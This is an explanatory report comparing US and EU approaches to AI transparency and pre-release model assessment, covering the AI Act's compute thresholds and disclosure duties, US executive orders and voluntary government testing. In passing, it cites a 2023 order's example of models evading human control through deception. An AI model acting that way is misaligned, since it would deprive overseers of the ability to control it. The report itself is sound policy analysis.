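# AI transparency and pre-release assessment in the United States and the European Union

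## What do the United States and the European Union each have in place?

AI transparency rules govern what companies disclose about how they made their AI models, what the models can do and what risks they carry. Pre-release assessment is any testing or review of a model or product before it becomes available, by anyone, whether or not a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires developers to document their models and to assess the most powerful ones for serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. The United States has no comparable federal statute. Federal agencies test new models by agreement with the developers, and presidents have set policy largely by executive order, so it has changed several times in three years. Federal law does require review before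 sale in some product sectors, such as medical devices.

### Models, products and evaluations

A model is the trained core of an AI product, made up mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer uses these weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most people use models only through products. ChatGPT, for instance, combines OpenAI's GPT models with a chat window, instructions, filters and tools such as web search. Other companies can build their own products on the same models. A bank might use one for a customer service assistant, and a hospital might use one to draft medical notes, without needing to know much about how OpenAI trained it.

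The AI Act calls the finished product an "AI system". According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), a model is an essential component of a system but becomes one only with further parts, such as a user interface. President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, 2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, made almost the same distinction. It defined a model as a component of an information system, and an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI.

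The distinction matters because frameworks such as the AI Act are meant to give model providers and system providers separate obligations. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) makes this point and adds that the terms do not fit current technology well. (The Act uses "provider" for what this report calls a developer.) The split also has a practical reason. If a hiring tool treats applicants unfairly, the cause may lie in the model or in what the tool's maker built around it. Testing the model alone could miss the second cause, and testing the hiring tool would reveal little about the hundreds of other products that use the same model. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products.

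A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model a set of tasks and score its output against a standard they fixed beforehand. To measure hacking ability, for example, they might set up a copy of a program with a known flaw and count how often the model finds the flaw and writes a working attack. Another common method is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a system misbehave. Executive Order 14110 defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer.

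A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in an evaluation clearly has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or the wrong instructions.

Access is a separate problem because only the developer holds the model before release. A government that wants to test it at that stage needs either the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access.

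### The legal force of a regulation and of an executive order

The European Union's AI Act is a regulation. According to *European Union regulations*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies in the member states without any national law to carry it out. It can place obligations on companies and individuals, and it can give people rights that they may invoke before national courts. Under Article 2, the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. "Placing on the market" means first making a model or product available in the EU in the course of business, and it triggers most of the Act's duties.

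A regulation is also fairly hard to undo. The Commission can adjust non-essential details by itself if the regulation gives it that power, but changing anything essential takes a new legislative act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed such an act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and, among other changes, postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

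An executive order is a written directive from the US president. In *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide, Richards (2021) explained that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Another Research Service paper with the same title quotes a widely accepted description from a 1957 House committee report, according to which executive orders generally govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly".

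A president can tell the Commerce Department to set up a testing program, but cannot make a company hand over its model by executive order alone. If a statute already lets the government demand something from companies, the president can instruct an agency to use that power. The company's legal duty to comply then comes from the statute. Courts can review whether the president had the authority he relied on.

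Executive orders are also much easier to reverse. Richards noted that a later president can generally revoke any order, and that Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power. Executive Order 14110, for example, imposed far-reaching requirements on companies but was soon revoked.

### The United States since 2023

US federal policy on advanced models began on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made pledges that the White House published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The announcement gave the government no way to enforce these pledges, and Biden's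 staff were already drafting an executive order.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed agencies, but section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. That section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require ongoing reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

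Danger is hard to measure in advance, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could define something better. Developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetical step such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report those as well. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they don't reach that maximum.

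Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights, and how their models had performed in red-team tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had chosen to run. Section 4.2 did not require official approval before a release.

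The reporting duty did take effect. In January 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) stated that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, "especially AI safety test results". That September the Commerce Department proposed a standing rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would have required quarterly reports and kept the 10^26 threshold.

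Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other Biden-era actions, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Because revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it, a further order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, required officials to review all those agency actions. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind, as the law allowed, any that stood in the way of American "AI dominance", and to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

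The AI Safety Institute, a testing unit created inside NIST under Biden, survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with regulation, and also told CAISI to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The testing work seems to have changed less than the rhetoric. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

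In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. This ability alarmed federal officials, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The revoked 2023 order had listed the same danger.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first, and reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up a voluntary process for government testing before release. In September six companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments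 with the president, called the White House accord.

NHPR concluded in its report on the June order that any regulation would have to come from Congress. That seems right for something like a licensing system, but a little too strong as a general claim. Biden used his powers under an existing law to make the 2024 reports compulsory.

### The European Union since 2021

The EU took longer to act and has changed course less. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order. For a while, both the US and the EU were moving toward compulsory reporting. The Parliament endorsed the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

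The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* phases in the Act's rules over four years. Bans on certain uses of AI applied from 2 February 2025. The duties on general-purpose AI models followed on 2 August 2025, a few weeks after the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show compliance. The Digital Omnibus did not change the August 2025 date or the start of enforcement a year later.

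For the year in between, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order them to correct problems and fine them (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It uses these powers through its AI Office, which supervises such models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so the largest developers face a maximum far above €15 million.

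### Timeline

| Date | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | |
| 9 December 2023 | | Parliament and Council reach an informal agreement on the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | | AI Act enters into force |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | |
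| 2 February 2025 | | First bans apply |
| 3 June 2025 | Commerce Department turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI | |
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties on general-purpose AI models apply |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces new testing agreements | |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | |
| 8 July 2026 | | Parliament and Council amend the AI Act |
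| 2 August 2026 | | Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | |

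## Which models and companies are covered?

The AI Act classifies general-purpose AI models mainly by how much computing power their training used, and it applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market. The US federal designation depends on how good a model is at hacking. The designation imposes no duties on developers, and taking part is voluntary.

### The EU's two thresholds

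The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model requires "significant generality" and excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It sets no numerical threshold, so a developer could not easily tell whether a borderline model was covered.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore added a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. That is roughly the amount of computing needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.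 The Commission raised the figure because several of the small models it had based the draft on came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it did not think the Act should target.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription program trained with 10^24 operations exceeds the compute threshold and produces text, but it isn't a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it has unusually broad abilities. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

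The second threshold, set in the Act itself, is a hundred times higher. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies it as a model with systemic risk, and its developer has extra safety duties. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to such capabilities, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

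Neither threshold has changed since the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no edits to Article 51. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, mentions no other amendment to the Act. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art.

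### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Companies have to reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notice may therefore arrive months before the model exists. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking the total, since later training could push the model above it. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The developer can choose any method it judges accurate to within 30 percent.

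When submitting the notice, a developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof and might submit measured or forecast test scores, along with details of the model's design and training data. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exclusion because it considers a risky model to be risky even with good filters. The extra duties apply during the Commission's review and end only if it accepts the argument.

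The standard for such arguments changes as "the most advanced models" improve. The case for a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations is probably stronger now than it would have been in 2024. The European Commission plans to consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts set up under the Act. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study from the Commission's research center that proposes using a model's number of users as a key indicator of systemic risk. This would help identify a moderately capable model that a large part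 of the population relies on.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the current procedure, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### A worked example

For an ordinary language model, developers can estimate training computing with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

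A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. An error of 30 percent would not bring the estimate below the threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would just reach the threshold with about 111 billion parameters.

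Developers can also calculate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

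The formula works less well for other designs and training methods. Many models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If our model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the true total would be about 3.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. Using all 400 billion in the formula would give a total ten times too high. The Commission recommends the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

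Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to favor the attempts that scored well. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters first trains on 10 trillion tokens of text, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. It then generates 6 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Each of these tokens takes roughly eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it, which adds 4.8 × 10^24. The total is 1.08 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold, but a developer that counted only the original text would put the model well under it.

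The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. This includes computing used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even samples the developer throws away. The rule also seems to cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and an estimate based on hardware would include them too.

Computing used to run a finished model does not count. Many models give better answers when they have more time to reason, so two models with the same training total can have very different abilities. The count also excludes the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one, which is called distillation. The smaller model can gain much of the parent's ability and remain below 10^25. In such cases the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate.

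### Open-source and modified models

Developers of free and open-source models are partly exempt. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about either.

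To qualify for the exemption, a developer must make the weights available for download, publish information on the model's architecture and use, and license the model so that anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A license does not qualify if it bars commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and earns money from advertising there. It may still sell optional support, and the license may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

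The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that gave away the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would have the same duties as one that sold access to it.

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company normally counts as the developer of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet this test.

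A company above the limit must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version is one too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. When the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

The one-third rule measures the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its danger because a small amount of extra training can be enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. However, the threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission has some room to act on a small but dangerous change. One of the studies the European Commission (2025) published alongside its work on the guidelines proposes judging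 modified models by changes in their behavior.

### Companies outside the EU and older models

A US company places its model on the EU market when it first offers the model there through a chatbot, an app, a download or a cloud service. The company must appoint a representative in the EU beforehand, unless the open-source exemption applies.

The Act can also cover a developer that deals with no one in Europe. Suppose a US company supplies a model to a Japanese firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The US company is responsible for the model unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, in which case the Japanese firm is responsible.

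Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms. The Commission treats a developer's further training as part of the same model, so a company could apparently keep improving a model from early 2025 and still have the later deadline. A model built from a new main training run would not qualify. Developers of older models do not have to retrain them where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify each such case.

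### Covered frontier models in the United States

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers models based on their cyber capabilities rather than a computing threshold. Section 3(a) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model is a "covered frontier model" if it passes a level on this benchmark set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects classified networks. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but does not need their consent.

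A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies for the designation. If it does, the developer may give federal agencies early access. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

The order has no rules on company size or location and no open-source exemption. These are hardly necessary, because designation as a "covered frontier model" carries no duties. The order's scope is narrower than that of the AI Act or Biden's 2023 order, since only hacking ability counts. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered.

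### Public computing thresholds and secret capability tests

The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper by the model developer Cohere, lists other advantages: outsiders can verify the measure, and it works across different systems. The same published number also applies to every company, and anyone can argue that it is too high or too low.

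Verification is difficult because the Commission depends largely on developers' own estimates. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss possible checks, including comparing different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. They also recommend reviewing the threshold regularly. A fixed threshold becomes less useful over time because more ordinary models cross it as chips get cheaper, while better training methods allow more capable models to stay below it.

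A capability test measures the danger directly, so it can cover a small model that hacks well and exclude a large one that does not. There are also good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. Developers could train their models to pass or fail a published test, and attackers might learn from its tasks which weaknesses the government knows about.

But secrecy also means that a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will be covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA holds every company to the same standard. The test also requires a working model and someone willing to hand it over. These limitations are tolerable while the designation is voluntary. They would be much harder to defend if legal duties depended on the designation, because a company could not easily challenge a standard it was not allowed to see.

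For a binding law, a public computing threshold seems the better first filter, as long as regulators then look at what the model can do. The AI Act works roughly this way, since computing creates only a presumption about capabilities. The capability test can be public too. Another study in the same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying high-impact capabilities by combining scores from public benchmarks, such as GPQA-diamond for science questions and HumanEval for programming. However, such a score would measure general ability and would be little help in judging whether a model could break into a computer network.

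## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Only the summary has to be public. In the United States, no general federal statute requires developers to publish documentation or safety test results. Federal agencies must request some documentation when they buy language models, but the public depends mainly on what companies choose to release.

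| Audience | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Technical documentation, on request | No general duty; developers share information by agreement |
| Companies that build on a model | Information on its abilities and limits, before they ask | Whatever the contract provides |
| The public | Summary of training data; notices and labels on AI output | No general duty; many developers publish system cards |
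| Government buyers | No special right under Article 53 | Documentation that agencies must request from sellers |

### Regulators

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to document how it trained, tested and evaluated its model and to keep that documentation up to date. The AI Office and national authorities receive the documentation only if they ask for it, so they may never have read it for a model that is already on sale.

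artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum contents. Every developer must record the model's architecture and number of parameters, the computing power and energy its training used, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. The file must also cover where the training data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how it looked for bias. For a model with systemic risk, the developer adds a detailed account of its evaluation methods and results and of any red-teaming. Signatories of the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a separate safety report on each such model, the Model Report.

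The Code's *Model Documentation Form* puts all this into a standard questionnaire and marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. National authorities must request information through the AI Office, and a request must state its legal basis and purpose. Developers that don't use the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. xAI, for example, signed the safety chapter of the Code but rejected the transparency chapter.

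US regulators have no comparable right to documentation on every advanced model. Biden's reporting rule came closest to granting one, but it lapsed with his executive order. The government now relies on voluntary testing to learn about models before release, under a framework that is partly secret.

### Companies that build on a model

A hospital software company that wants to use a language model to draft medical notes needs to know where the model tends to fail. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the model's developer to give the company enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet its own duties under the Act. The developer must supply this without being asked, but may protect its trade secrets. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model has systemic risk.

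Article 53 gives companies that integrate a model into their own systems a right to the model's documentation. A hospital that buys a finished note-taking product has no such right under the article, and neither does a government ministry that subscribes to a chatbot.

In the US, a company in the same position depends on its contract and the developer's published material. A large customer can negotiate for test results, while a small one usually has to accept standard terms. Federal law gives both some protection against false claims, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices.

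### Copyright holders

Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically ("text and data mining"), unless the copyright holder has reserved that right. The policy must cover how the developer will find and respect these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate.

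Many website owners make the reservation in a robots.txt file, which lists the automated programs, or crawlers, that should stay away from the site. But an owner has to know a crawler's name to single it out, and if someone copies a novelist's book onto another website, the novelist has no control over that site's robots.txt file.

The Act does not require developers to publish the policy, but the Commission encourages them to outline it in their training data summary.

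### The public summary and its template

The summary is due by the day the developer places the model on the EU market. It must appear on the developer's website and wherever else the developer distributes the model. If the developer trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must fill in. The level of detail depends on the source of the data:

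- **Public datasets.** The developer names and links to every "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3 percent of the public datasets it used for that type of content. If it used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it must name each dataset above 300 billion tokens.
- **Web pages it collected itself.** It names its crawlers, describes their behavior, gives the dates of collection and lists the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content. A developer that used content from 2 million domains would list 200,000. Smaller companies list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
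- **Licensed data.** It states only whether it has commercial licenses and for which types of content, because the copyright holders already know what they signed.
- **Other private datasets.** It names those that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.
- **User data.** It identifies the products and services that supplied the data.
- **Synthetic data.** It names any models on the market that generated training material for the new one.

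Developers do not have to list individual works or reveal how much of each source they used. They report the total amount of text, images, audio and video only in three very broad ranges. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a website outside the top 10 percent, but developers may refuse.

### An example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September, the day before the model's EU release. It follows the order of the template.

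| What the template asks for | What OpenAI answered |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens (the top range) |
| Large public datasets, with links | Common Crawl, without a link or version |
| Commercial licenses: yes or no | "Other", with a note about broad partnerships |
| Names of crawlers | GPTBot |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Top 10 percent of domains | Five categories of website and no names |
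| Products that supplied user data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among others, plus unnamed specialized models |

Some of this is useful to website owners, who learn which crawler to block, and to ChatGPT users, who learn that OpenAI may have trained the model on their conversations unless they opted out. The summary also shows that OpenAI used its earlier models to write training material for the new one and worked with professionals who created examples of office work.

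In the template's questions about user data, OpenAI ticked "no" for training on interactions with the model itself, then "yes" for training on interactions with its other products. The first answer may be literally correct, since the public could not use GPT-6 Astra before its release. But a reader who saw only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on people's chats.

The summary is much less useful to a publisher that wants to know whether OpenAI used its articles. OpenAI describes the main sites it crawled in terms too broad to identify particular sites, such as "legal and government resources" and "document-hosting and sharing services". A publisher might also search Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages, but the archive comes out in dated versions, and the publisher cannot tell which pages were in the training data without knowing which version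 was used.

The dates are also odd, because March 2013 is more than two years before OpenAI was founded and about ten years before it introduced GPTBot. The summary names no other crawler and does not explain who collected the earlier material.

OpenAI's summary appears to breach Article 53, which requires developers to follow the template, because it omits the list of domain names. OpenAI could argue that categories are enough, since the Commission's notice describes the domain list as a summary in "narrative form". This argument seems weak, because a footnote in the same notice specifies actual domain names, such as "example.com", and the template repeats the 10 percent rule. The AI Office may not consider the omission a breach. OpenAI dated the summary nine days after the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, which covered copyright as well as safety.

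### How other developers have filled in the template

For most of the first year, the largest developers published no summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of training data in the documents that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template without claiming to be an official summary.

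The researchers scored all five documents on 242 questions about whether the information was clear, complete and easy to use. The Apertus models from the Swiss AI Initiative got the best grades, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

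Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and the lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. Even researchers had trouble finding some of the summaries.

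A C grade does not by itself prove a breach, because the lab, to which two of the January paper's authors belong, scores optional fields as mandatory. The count of 20 missing summaries depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. That omission would be lawful if Sol were a version of Luna trained on much the same data. The absence of domain names is firmer evidence of a breach, because the template explicitly calls for them.

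### Notices and labels on AI output

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a company that makes a finished AI system must design it so that people know when they are interacting with AI, according to the European Commission. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), this applies whatever the system's risk category, unless the use of AI is obvious from the context. The company must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated or manipulated content.

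The marks are meant to be read by software, such as a social network's detection tool. One method is to attach a note to an image file to record that an AI made the image, but a screenshot won't contain the note. Another is to hide a faint pattern in the pixels, which can survive copying but may not survive heavy editing. For text, a program can use certain words slightly more often, in a pattern that a detector recognizes, although rewriting weakens the pattern.

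Organizations that use AI systems also have disclosure duties. They must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them or categorize them by biometric data. They must also disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. A newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-drafted story on an election if an editor has reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility for it, but a website that publishes such stories automatically must label them.

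A separate code of practice, drafted by independent experts, covers marking and labeling. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. One part covers marking by the makers of AI systems, and the other covers labeling by the organizations that use them. The code is voluntary, but according to the law firm Reed Smith, it has now been formally recognized as adequate, so following it is a way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission added guidelines on the scope of Article 50 on 20 July.

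Article 50 now applies in full to both old and new systems. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market by then until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The maximum fines are the same as for developers of general-purpose models, with lower limits for smaller firms.

The US has no general federal law requiring chatbots to identify themselves or companies to label AI-generated content.

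### What US developers tell the public

As of early December 2026, general federal law in the US did not require developers to publish anything about a powerful model's training data or safety tests in order to release it. When the EU template came out in July 2025, the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* concluded that no other major jurisdiction had equivalent duties. The US still has none at the federal level, though some states have passed disclosure laws, including one in California on training data.

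Securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, to describe their main business risks in annual reports, and investors can sue over statements that are materially false or misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. This standard is meant for investors and is poorly suited to identifying safety information that should be disclosed. A failed safety test might be material for a small company with one model but not for Alphabet, which has many other sources of income. A model could also pose a serious danger to the public without much affecting its developer's profits. The risk sections of these reports tend to be general warnings about lawsuits, regulation and damage to reputation.

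The most detailed public information on safety comes from system cards, also called model cards, which are reports that developers publish alongside their models. They usually cover what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what went wrong. They often contain far more about dangerous abilities than the EU's training data summary, which has no section on safety tests. Europeans who want to read about a model's hacking ability may therefore turn to the same voluntary documents as Americans.

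The developer decides what goes into a system card, and can leave out a bad result or publish no card. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a survey that found that only 44.2 percent of models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had a model card. Most of those models come from small teams, so the figure is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google, but it does show how uneven documentation is when nobody requires it.

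### Government buyers in the United States

The US government has more leverage as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, including about what is uncertain, and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, turned these two principles into instructions for federal purchasing.

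An agency that invites bids for a language model must ask the seller for four things:

1. the policy on acceptable uses of the model
2. a model, system or data card, which often summarizes the training process, known risks and test scores
3. guides or other resources for users
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

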